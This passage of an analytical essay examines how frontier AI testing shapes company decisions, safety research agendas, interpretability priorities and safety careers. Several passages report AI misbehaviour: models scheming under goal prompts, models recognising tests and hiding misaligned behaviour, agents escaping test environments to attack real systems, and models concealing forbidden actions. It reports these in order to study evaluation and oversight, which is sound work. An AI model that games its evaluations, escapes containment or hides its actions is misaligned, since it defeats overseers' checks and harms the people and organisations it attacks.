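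Dependence on the companies remains the strongest objection, and METR partly concedes it. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied that it had audited GPT-4 or Claude, called that work informal pilots, and said it had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. Its later conduct counts against the charge of silence, since it published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold even though Anthropic's own report put the company below it. But METR could do so only because Anthropic had shown it the private report and had not removed that conclusion.

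### Incentives and borrowed authority

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, Leicht supports evaluations but thinks the politics around them could ruin their credibility. One concern is that the same donors fund evaluators and the policy groups that want to make evaluations compulsory, which gives opponents an easy line of attack. Another is that frightening results about a model's abilities suit almost everyone, because they bring attention to the evaluator and advertise the developer's model as powerful.

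People also interpret such results differently. If a model schemes after a tester has told it to pursue a goal at all costs, some readers are worried by the scheming, while sceptics think the model was just following instructions. Leicht's most serious concern is that each time an alarming result is followed by an ordinary release, people learn to ignore the next one. If the release turns out harmless, sceptics can say that the evaluators raised a false alarm.

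Leicht proposes that someone turn each set of results into a recommendation, from "don't release" to "release without limits", and state whether a finding concerns the present model or the general direction of progress. This would help a great deal, because a company that disagreed would have to reject the recommendation openly. Evaluators understandably resist the idea, since a recommendation requires judging how much risk is acceptable, and an evaluator that often advised against release might lose its access. Leicht would also have commercial firms run the tests and public bodies or civil society groups commission them. The White House accord has adopted only half of this arrangement, because the AI companies themselves hire the auditors.

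Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, are more sceptical. A technical standard, such as one for medical devices, is a way of doing something that subject experts and other interested parties have agreed on, usually with a recognised body's approval. Testers then check products against it. In AI, the tests came first, and companies and governments began to talk about them as if they were agreed standards. A company can therefore choose tests that suit it and still appear to meet an objective requirement. When its engineers write tests for child safety or election interference, they also gain authority over questions that other people know more about.

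Abdu and Jacobs cite as an example Dario Amodei's testimony to the US Senate, in which he compared AI with cars and aeroplanes, said the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and called for money to improve it. They read this as an argument for delaying regulation and leaving the companies' experts at the centre of it. That reading is a little harsh, since the science was immature and a bad test written into law could do harm. But their wider point fits the evidence well, because companies wrote most of the thresholds in use and the EU's Code defines best practice partly by what developers accept. They want standards to come before tests and the public to have a say in both, though they don't expect this to remove the politics.

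### Delays, restrictions and stronger safeguards

The record since 2025 offers a direct check on whether testing changes what companies do.

| Decision | What led to it | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, May 2025 | Tests could not rule out significant help with weapons | Test |
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations, April 2026 | A leap in hacking ability | Test |
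| OpenAI withdraws a model from its staff, by July 2026 | Misbehaviour that earlier tests had missed | Incident |
| OpenAI pauses some training, summer 2026 | Mainly the break-in at Hugging Face | Incident |
| UK AISI stops its riskiest cyber tests for two months, July 2026 | Agents acted against real people and organisations | Incident |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra and delays its release, August 2026 | Tests could not rule out critical hacking ability | Test, soon after an incident |
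| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, September 2026 | A research model reached the internet | Incident |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new advanced models, November 2026 | Safety work had to catch up with development | Unclear |

Other companies besides Anthropic also responded to biology tests. Bengio and colleagues found that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. So testing does change decisions, and Leicht's fear that everyone would learn to ignore the results has not come true so far. But tests don't always have much effect. Gemini 3 Pro crossed Google's alert threshold for hacking, and Google still released it.

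The essay's narrower claim about outside testing is better supported. The tests that led to these decisions seem to have been mainly the companies' own, and no outside evaluator's result blocked a release in any of the seven cases. Outsiders have had more influence on safeguards, because METR and the UK institute report the flaws they find to developers. This influence is useful, but a company can accept it and still control its launches.

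Tests and incidents have also led to different kinds of action. After a worrying test, companies added protections, slowed down or limited who could use the model. After an incident, they stopped training or took a model away from their own staff. An incident leaves victims, lawsuits and questions from regulators, and nobody can dispute that the model was able to do what it did. People can usually still argue about how a test result applies to real life. The two categories overlap, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test and probably made OpenAI more cautious about Astra a few weeks later.

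A table also makes the causes of these decisions look more certain than they are. Holding back Mythos Preview advertised the model's power, which is consistent with Leicht's argument, although Anthropic gave up some revenue to do it. Some effects of testing may also be missing from the public record, because a company that retrains or drops a model after a bad result has little reason to announce it.

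All three decisions that the table attributes to tests concerned what a model could do in biology or hacking, and none followed from a test of whether a model would deceive people or act against instructions. This is partly because most company thresholds measure ability, but more because tests of behaviour are weak. A model that recognises such a test can make the result worthless, and OpenAI discovered some of its models' worst behaviour only once staff were using the models.

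## Effects on what safety researchers study

Tests for deception are weak partly because nobody understands well enough why models behave as they do. Finding out takes slow research that may fail, but a company preparing a launch wants an answer within weeks. Routine testing may therefore have drawn researchers towards questions they can answer with a number before a release date. This concern is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

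### What would count as evidence

A shift in what safety researchers study could be visible in the share of papers on each subject, the share of grant money, the size of research teams, and the agendas that teams publish. These records would have to cover several years before and after 2023, when companies began writing tests into their policies.

In a growing field, slower research can gain researchers even as evaluations take up a larger share of the field. Suppose 20 of 100 safety researchers work on evaluations in one year, and 100 of 300 do so a few years later. The share working on evaluations has risen from 20% to 33%, but the number working on everything else has also risen, from 80 to 200. Even if the number doing slower research fell, the cause could be something other than the growth of evaluations, such as a research method that disappointed the people using it.

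No public series appears to track safety papers or grants by subject across the whole period, so the case that evaluation changed what safety researchers study rests on indirect evidence. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates how many people work on each research agenda, but its ranges can be wide (30 to 60 full-time researchers for one branch of interpretability), and one year's estimate can't show a trend. Published agendas are easier to find, but Anthropic's *Alignment* page, for instance, lists "evaluation and oversight" beside alignment training as the team's two lines of work without saying how many people do each.

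### The harms that developers seldom report

Release testing mostly leaves out some social harms. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored the reporting on each of seven social impacts from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly), and interviewed ten people who worked for developers.

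Outside evaluators averaged 2.64 and developers 0.77. The gap held in all seven categories, but the team's search method probably exaggerates it. The team searched for outside papers by subject, so a paper in the bias category was usually about bias. But a developer's report has to cover a whole model, and it scores zero for every subject it leaves out.

The change over time is more revealing. The study's quarterly figures give these averages for the 17 models released in 2022 and the 47 released in the first nine months of 2025:

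| Subject of the developer's report | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive models from the same company, so new developers that never reported much could explain only some of the overall decline. Meta, for example, reported its tests for bias in some detail with its early Llama models but only vaguely with its latest release. The working conditions of people who label data or screen disturbing material were the least covered subject overall. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned them, and outsiders hardly covered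 them either, because they can't see a company's contracts.

Reputation and law seem to influence what companies report at least as much as measurability does. Environmental reporting fell furthest, even though electricity use is much easier to quantify than deception. One interviewee explained that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that their company played down bias in the current political climate, and that evaluations often ran only if they helped adoption or affected business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". Reporting on sensitive content did comparatively well because it is easier to measure and because a toxic chatbot embarrasses its owner.

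The last of those reasons does connect the decline to the institutions around testing. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to test for four risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but none of them closely matches a row in the table. A company that tests for what the Code requires therefore has little reason to test for what the table lists.

Still, the study can't show that work on catastrophic risks displaced work on social ones. Reuel and colleagues left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute because those reports concern other dangers, such as biological weapons, so the study has nothing to compare the decline with. The scores also measure how much a report discloses, and a company may run tests it never publishes. The study does establish that independent researchers haven't abandoned bias or harmful content. Most of the missing knowledge is available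 only to developers, so more outside researchers wouldn't supply it.

### Why so few studies involve people

Safety researchers seldom study people directly, even though whether AI harms people depends partly on the people themselves. To find out why, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them for *Studying People to Study AI*. They defined human research broadly, including interviews, surveys, fieldwork and experiments.

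In every discipline, researchers valued these methods more than they used them. They rated lack of time the biggest obstacle, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), followed by funding at 2.3 and access to participants at 1.8. Career worries scored 0.9. One interviewee dropped a planned neuroscience study of people working with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, after losing a grant. Another said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Both figures are individual estimates, and neuroscience is an expensive kind of human study, but a study at a tenth of the price would still cost more than 30 times as much as the computational paper.

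Release schedules could plausibly do harm by leaving researchers too little time for some studies. Researchers can rerun a benchmark the same afternoon a developer updates a model, but one interviewee pointed out that they can't always run a new human study for each update. Anthropic had the same problem with its laboratory trial on biological weapons.

But most of the obstacles Bo and colleagues describe predate release testing. Some supervisors discouraged students from working with human subjects. One student, whose supervisor "just wants to improve on the benchmarks", was fitting other interests into a doctorate that had to look like ordinary AI research. Another avoided human studies for fear that colleagues in a theoretical group would dismiss them as "woman" research. Companies and nonprofits often lacked an ethics board to approve human studies. These habits of computer science would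 probably persist even if every company stopped testing.

Researchers' training also affected which methods they preferred. When asked how to study particular risks, technical researchers preferred human methods less strongly than sociotechnical researchers, who study technology together with the people around it. Some of the technical researchers' doubts about these methods were reasonable, since several interviewees from other disciplines also thought existing experiments were badly designed. Other doubts came from unfamiliarity, such as one researcher's suspicion that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate.

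The survey probably overstates the field's interest in human research. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring disciplines together, and the interviewees had volunteered to talk further about the subject.

Testing has also created demand for studies that measure a model's average effect across many participants. Several interviewees favoured uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people and which a company needs when deciding whether a model has crossed a weapons threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute has run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people and published the results in *Science*. Long interviews with ten people harmed by a chatbot might explain how the harm came about, but they wouldn't produce a figure to compare with a threshold. If testing has narrowed research on people, it has most likely done so by favouring studies that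 produce such figures.

### The community that chose the risks

A different explanation concerns the period before testing was routine. In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. It was built on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the study of risks to humanity's existence.

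Ahmed and co-authors describe four activities that held the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, decides on a career in reducing AI risk, and takes a job at a company that builds language models, where the student still reads papers on the forums. At each step, the people who advise the student, judge the work, and decide what is important come from the same community.

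In 2022, the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, strengthened the community by making large grants to its organisations and projects. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt that year, but by then the community's members worked throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, and governments had begun to consult them.

On this account, the community had already settled on catastrophe as the main concern before it built tests for it, so testing was not what turned researchers away from social harms. The early history of testing fits this account. ARC's test of GPT-4 grew out of an existing worry about power-seeking, and some of Apollo Research's first grants came from the field's largest funder.

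The account has weaknesses. Knowing where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true, and some of the community's stranger-sounding worries have held up rather well. In the summer of 2026, for example, AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Ahmed and co-authors also chose not to examine parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers, in depth. Every academic field has favoured funders, meeting places and career paths, so without a comparison it's hard to say whether this one was unusually closed.

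The field has broadened as well. Bo and colleagues take the criticism seriously, but they note that AI safety now includes work on governance and on whole systems of people and machines. Of their 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one research area. Technical researchers still collaborated across disciplines least often, and one participant felt that even a conference designed to mix the groups favoured safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". The field probably includes a wider range of researchers than in 2022, but much of the money probably still goes to its core groups.

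Safety researchers also disagree about what to study. One of their sharpest recent disputes is about interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it.

### Interpretability and the 18-month horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand neural networks completely. It planned to break a network into meaningful parts and describe how they work together to produce its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

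At first sight this looks like the shift that critics of testing fear. The reasons Lindsey gives are more specific:

- **Current safety work needs it.** Staff want to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will shape later models.
- **Written reasoning is becoming less informative.** Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Monitors that read only a model's words may therefore miss more.
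- **Incidents need investigating.** After models attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, somebody had to find out why. The answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

Launch deadlines aren't among these reasons. The second reason comes from a change in the models, and the third from accidents, some of which happened during tests. The original aim had also proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translations in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A horizon of six to 18 months is also far longer than the week or so that outside testers often get before a launch. The change is good evidence that researchers have shortened their horizons, but much weaker evidence that release testing was the cause.

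Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, one more closely linked to evaluation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) opens with an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. Researchers suspected that the model was recognising the tests, so they found a pattern in its internal activity associated with that recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. This figure is rough, because the correction was only partial and a model altered in this way may not behave quite as it would in ordinary use, but it is still far more informative than the original 0%.

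Nanda and colleagues had another reason for changing course, which complicates the complaint about numbers. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's activity into simpler features, and judged progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given improvement meant for safety. The team learned more from testing whether the features helped with practical tasks, such as building a classifier that still worked on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly didn't. So the older, more ambitious research had also relied on a number, which was a worse guide than the practical tasks. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

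The announcement drew a long argument in the comments. One commenter objected that demanding a plan for impact within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for. The same person complained that most of the field now aimed to write "a really persuasive memo to send to politicians", but exempted the DeepMind team from the worst of this criticism. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that people can reduce the risk substantially without understanding intelligence from first principles.

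A later critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, describes how a shift like this could reinforce itself. Looking inside a model takes more work than reading its answers, but reviewers judge both approaches by the same practical results. The surviving projects are then those that beat the easier method, whether or not they explain anything. This description of the pressure seems right, but the pressure may not always be bad, because a method that can't detect anything useful after years of work may not have produced much understanding either.

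Some researchers outside the two big teams still aim to explain networks completely. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata draws on work at the company Goodfire to argue that the field gave up on reading networks directly for a mistaken reason. Researchers had found neurons in an image model that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata attributes these mixed responses to the model's design and to weak tools. Ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this account a working hypothesis. If it holds for large language models, the two big teams may have turned away from complete explanation just as it was becoming feasible, a kind of mistake that a short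 horizon makes more likely.

### The research that testing created

Testing has also given researchers new problems, some fairly deep. The clearest example is translating a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to contain information about what the model was doing.

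This training doesn't require the description to be readable or true, and it can contain things the model never "thought", so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Evaluators needed to detect such cases, so the method had an immediate use and made the evaluation more informative. It also answered a question about models' inner states that interpretability researchers would have wanted to ask anyway.

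Measurement has become a research subject in its own right. METR introduced time horizons to measure how capable a model was, and there is now a small literature of statistical criticism of them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These measures describe a company over time rather than test a model before launch, which brings them closer to what a regulator worried about runaway progress would need.

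Safety cases also arose from the limits of testing. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that mainstream AI research rewards good average performance, whereas a safety claim depends on rare failures. If a system scores 99.9%, the 0.1% of cases it got wrong are more informative than the score. Navaie wants researchers to support safety claims with safety cases, and to face stricter demands where a failure would be worse or harder to reverse.

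Alignment research seems a long way from that standard. In a pilot review of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations seriously, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie coded the papers alone. Even so, the 95% interval for zero out of ten reaches only about 28%, so independent checking of this research is unlikely to be common, although outside scrutiny of models is now routine.

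Company policies can also turn research questions into targets with deadlines. Anthropic set a goal of matching its bug bounty at finding jailbreaks. It described this as a research problem whose progress might be hard to predict, but still set a deadline, which its staff met. The goal suited a deadline because jailbreaks can be counted and the results compared with the bug bounty's. A goal such as "explain why models deceive" has no similar measure, and managers who grade themselves on a public roadmap probably notice the difference.

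Some testers have moved into slower work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, the team builds prototype defences as well as finding emerging risks. Its recent projects include formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified. This is very different from scoring a model on hacking puzzles, but finding so many software flaws gives researchers a good reason to pursue it.

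Governments now pay for safety research too. The UK government founded its institute to test models, but the institute now also funds work that no single release depends on. It runs a grants programme for outside researchers and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and its stated mission includes developing ways to reduce risks as well as measuring them. Britain also supports long-term research through ARIA, a separate public research agency. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that its Safeguarded AI programme funds teams working on formal verification and on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. A breakdown of both bodies' grants by subject and year would be some of the best evidence available on whether testing has brought money to slower research or competed with it.

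## Effects on jobs and careers in AI safety

Testing has also changed who works in AI safety and for whom. By one pair of estimates, the field grew from about 400 full-time staff in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. It would probably have grown even without routine testing, since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 drew people to all kinds of AI work. But companies, nonprofits and governments now hire for jobs that hardly existed before testing became routine.

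### Counting the field

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) put the field at about 300 people in technical research and about 100 in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives about 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

For the later estimate, McAleese listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations that focus on the safety of very advanced AI or contribute significantly to it. McAleese guessed each one's number of full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one) from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. At large companies, the count covers dedicated safety teams but not engineers who occasionally work on safety. Readers pointed out that the list left out dozens of organisations and included one twice.

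McAleese also fitted growth curves to the data, and these show slower growth than a simple comparison of the two estimates:

| Staff | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth between the estimates | Yearly growth in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | About 30% |

The main reason is how the 2025 model estimates staff numbers for past years. In 2022, McAleese had assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its current size. The newer model applies each organisation's current staff count to every year since it began, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers as early as 2010. This raised the estimate of technical researchers in 2016 from fewer than 50 in the 2022 analysis to more than 100 in the 2025 one. McAleese accepted a reader's objection that the new figure for 2015 was too high.

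A model built this way counts new organisations but not hiring by existing ones, so its growth rates are probably too low. The simple comparison's rates are probably too high, because McAleese's later search found organisations that the earlier one had missed. The two methods roughly agree for technical staff, but their results for non-technical staff differ so much that they show little more than fast growth.

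The totals are uncertain too. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* reworked McAleese's earlier figures to estimate a 90% range of 110 to 552 technical staff. One reader of the 2025 analysis noticed that revisions kept raising the figures for past years, and suggested that the true number might be 50–100% higher than the latest count, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff instead of 600.

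### The jobs that testing created

Testing a frontier model takes several kinds of work:

- **Evaluation engineers** build the tasks and the software that lets a model attempt them. They also run the tests and check whether the model cheated.
- **Red teamers** range from experts in hacking or biology to people who need only persistence and imagination.
- **Threat specialists** work out how a harm could happen and which abilities it would require, as Google's experts did when they estimated the cost of each phase of a cyberattack.
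- **Risk and compliance staff** write the reports that policies and laws now require, and check that the company does what it has promised.

At frontier companies, safety research and putting safeguards into products are separate careers, according to MATS, a training programme that interviewed employers in late 2025. A safeguard has to reduce harmful answers without making the product worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. People can't learn to do this outside a frontier company, so the companies mostly fill safeguard jobs with their own engineers. Outsiders have a better chance in research, particularly if they know how to evaluate language models. Routine testing has therefore probably made it easier for outsiders to get into these companies.

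Demand still seems to be rising. Vacancies related to AI safety grew by 91% in a year, according to *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian report on LinkedIn data. The report also gives the highest pay for one job at each of four developers. METR's highest pay figure comes from *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), 金融界's Chinese summary of a Business Insider article.

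| Employer | Job | Highest yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Its best-paid vacancy | $503,000 |
| OpenAI | Data scientist on a safety team | $325,000 |
| Anthropic | Analyst who enforces safety rules, including those on child protection | $285,000 |
| Google | Strategist for child and family safety policy | $239,000, plus a bonus of up to 20% and shares |
| Meta | Programme manager for governance, risk and compliance | $209,000, plus bonus and shares |

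The table doesn't show that METR pays better than the companies, because the jobs differ and shares in a developer can be worth more than the salary. Employers also use the term "AI safety" broadly. Two of the four company jobs involve protecting children, which has little to do with the dangerous-capability tests in company frameworks. The 91% rise is therefore a poor guide to how many people test frontier models.

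Government testing bodies can't match these salaries. The US testing centre's whole budget of $10 million a year would pay fewer than 20 people at METR's top rate. The UK institute also pays less than companies do, but it has recruited well. Early access to unreleased models and the chance to advise ministers probably make up for some of the difference in pay.

### Fellowships as a way in

Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, which pay them to do research under an experienced mentor. MATS, the best documented of these, runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely. For summer 2026, it offered housing, meals, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 worth of computing. About three quarters of fellows stay for another six to 12 months. The mentors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute, among others. A fellow can therefore get to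 know developers, evaluators and government testers before taking a first job with any of them.

In its call for applications, MATS reported that it had trained 446 fellows in four years, and that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded organisations in the field. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, said Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". If the 80% figure applies to all 446 fellows, about 357 of them work in the field, equal to almost a third of McAleese's total for 2025.

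MATS doesn't explain on its recruiting page how it got the 80%, and such a page is likely to present alumni favourably. In an earlier survey, from 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes about their careers, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control and another 29% did alignment research independently, for a total of 78%.

People whose careers went well may have been more likely to answer the survey. The true share working in the field would be 36% (0.78 × 0.46) if none of the nonrespondents did, and 90% if all of them did. It is probably well above 36%, but the survey alone can't confirm that.

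Independent research is also less secure than a job. One respondent had applied for safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. Another felt after the programme that they had no place in the field.

The survey is even weaker evidence on whether MATS caused these careers. Among respondents, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the online forum LessWrong, and 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. An answer of "possibly" is weak evidence, and people selected for a competitive fellowship might well have found another way into the field, though they might also have gone elsewhere. Only one of the 72 respondents was working to make AI more capable. MATS first reported this share as 7%, then corrected it to 1.4%. Counting two people who answered late would raise it to 4.1%.

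### Why a field short of staff turns people away

According to 金融界, METR's leader, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in summer 2026 that METR could raise the money to grow many times over but couldn't find the people. METR had a staff of 35 at the time. Her account seems to conflict with the experience of applicants who can't find jobs in the field.

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, at companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Many talented juniors wanted to enter the field, but too few senior people could supervise them, since each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore preferred people who could work alone from the first day, and so trained fewer of the senior staff they would need later.

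The shortage also affects how organisations choose whom to hire. They can't risk a bad hire, so they rely most on having worked with the candidate or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they trust. They give little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". This is a sensible way for a small team to avoid mistakes, but it favours candidates who already know those trusted colleagues.

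Interviewees named several skills that candidates lacked. In technical work, the most valuable and hardest to teach was "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and keep a project to a sensible size without constant guidance. Many candidates also struggled to navigate a large company's code. In policy work, technically strong people often didn't know which agencies exist or how officials actually make rules, and interviewees thought candidates could learn this only inside government.

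Employers disagreed about how to test for these qualities. Some thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. The shorter trial is probably enough for a job with clear tasks, such as running established evaluations, but much less suitable for choosing someone to design new ones.

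AI may make it harder to start a career in the field. Interviewees reported that senior engineers got more out of coding agents because they could recognise badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it. The interviewees expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to run experiments and more people with good judgement. If organisations respond by hiring even fewer juniors, they will worsen their shortage of senior staff.

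Teichman's report summarises impressions without counting how many people held each view. It includes few interviews about governance, and MATS, which chose the organisations, has an interest in showing that the field needs training programmes. Still, the report's account of the shortage agrees with what Barnes said, and newer programmes seem to respond to the same shortage. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists recent additions, including a paid Anthropic residency for established technical leaders, a fellowship for senior security professionals and a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy. Most of the programmes on the map don't require a doctorate or earlier publications on machine learning.

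### Moves between companies, evaluators and governments

With so few experienced people, organisations often recruit from one another. Paul Christiano, for example, went from OpenAI to his own research centre and then to the US government's institute, which Christina Knight left for Scale AI. More recent moves include these:

| Person | From | To | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic, to help design Claude's character | November 2025 |
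| Joe Benton | Anthropic's safety team | METR | Announced September 2026 |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | Independent safety research | Announced September 2026 |

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) said he was speaking only for himself but had shown the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) linked Benton's and Engels's moves to concerns about increasingly capable AI.

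In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described former colleagues who were terrified of the systems they were building. They felt trapped because less careful people might take over if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Benton chose METR because he doubted that governments would restrain AI development as long as only the companies could see how fast it was going.

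Moves like these add to concerns that evaluators aren't independent. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and a former Anthropic employee working there may still own Anthropic shares, go easy on friends at the company or hold a grudge against it. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should own none of its equity doesn't address friendships or grudges.

But the same background makes a former employee useful. Someone who helped build a company's monitoring would know where to look for obscure flaws like the one METR found at Anthropic. METR could keep former employees from assessing their old company for a year or two, but that is when their knowledge is freshest. METR would probably do better to let them advise on an assessment, disclose that they did, and have colleagues without such ties write the conclusions.

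Moves from evaluators to companies carry a different risk, because an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it before anyone else knows about the plan. METR's high salaries partly protect against this, but a government institute that pays much less has to rely on its staff's sense of duty or on rules about later employment.

Some company employees also raise concerns publicly. 金融界 reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI might be advancing beyond human control. A dispute at OpenAI that autumn showed the risk for staff who deal with outsiders. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that they had broken clear rules on sensitive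 information and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems could still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

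OpenAI published no details of the violations, so outsiders can't tell who was right. The company may have had good grounds. No developer will give evaluators deep access if its staff are careless with secrets. But METR's investigation depended on OpenAI's employees to explain the evidence and fill in gaps, and employees who have seen three colleagues dismissed may answer the next evaluator's questions more cautiously. Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing with each evaluator, before work begins, on what staff may share.

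### Contract workers and volunteers

Much red teaming happens outside these well-paid careers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a workforce of employees, invited experts, security firms, contractors and volunteers. For its early red teaming, Anthropic enlisted several hundred untrained online workers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked leading language models at DEFCON, a hacking conference. Outside experts who test models may receive computing credits, job opportunities or prestige instead of money.

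Employees have the most secure jobs, but they may be unable to refuse a task, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. Contractors have fewer legal protections and little prospect of promotion. A contractor who finds a serious flaw gets much less from it than a MATS fellow would, because the fellow also leaves with a mentor's recommendation. As companies divide the work among more firms in different countries, it becomes harder to find out who does it and under what conditions.

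More senior people decide what many of these workers look for. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design, build or reuse collections of prompts for red teaming. The practitioners' training affected whether they treated the work as open exploration or as sorting answers into categories. They often thought about risk without considering who was using the model, for what purpose and in what kind of exchange. A collection of single questions in English, for example, can miss harm that develops over a long conversation or appears in another language. The study is good evidence about the people who design red-teaming data, but it doesn't show what contract work is like.

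### The mental strain of red teaming

Gillespie and colleagues compare red teaming with content moderation, in which people decide what to remove from social media. Both involve material about violence, hate, child abuse and self-harm. Social media companies also began by relying on their own engineers' judgement, then handed much of the work to distant contractors and were slow to notice that the work was harming them. Some moderators developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and several sued their employers.

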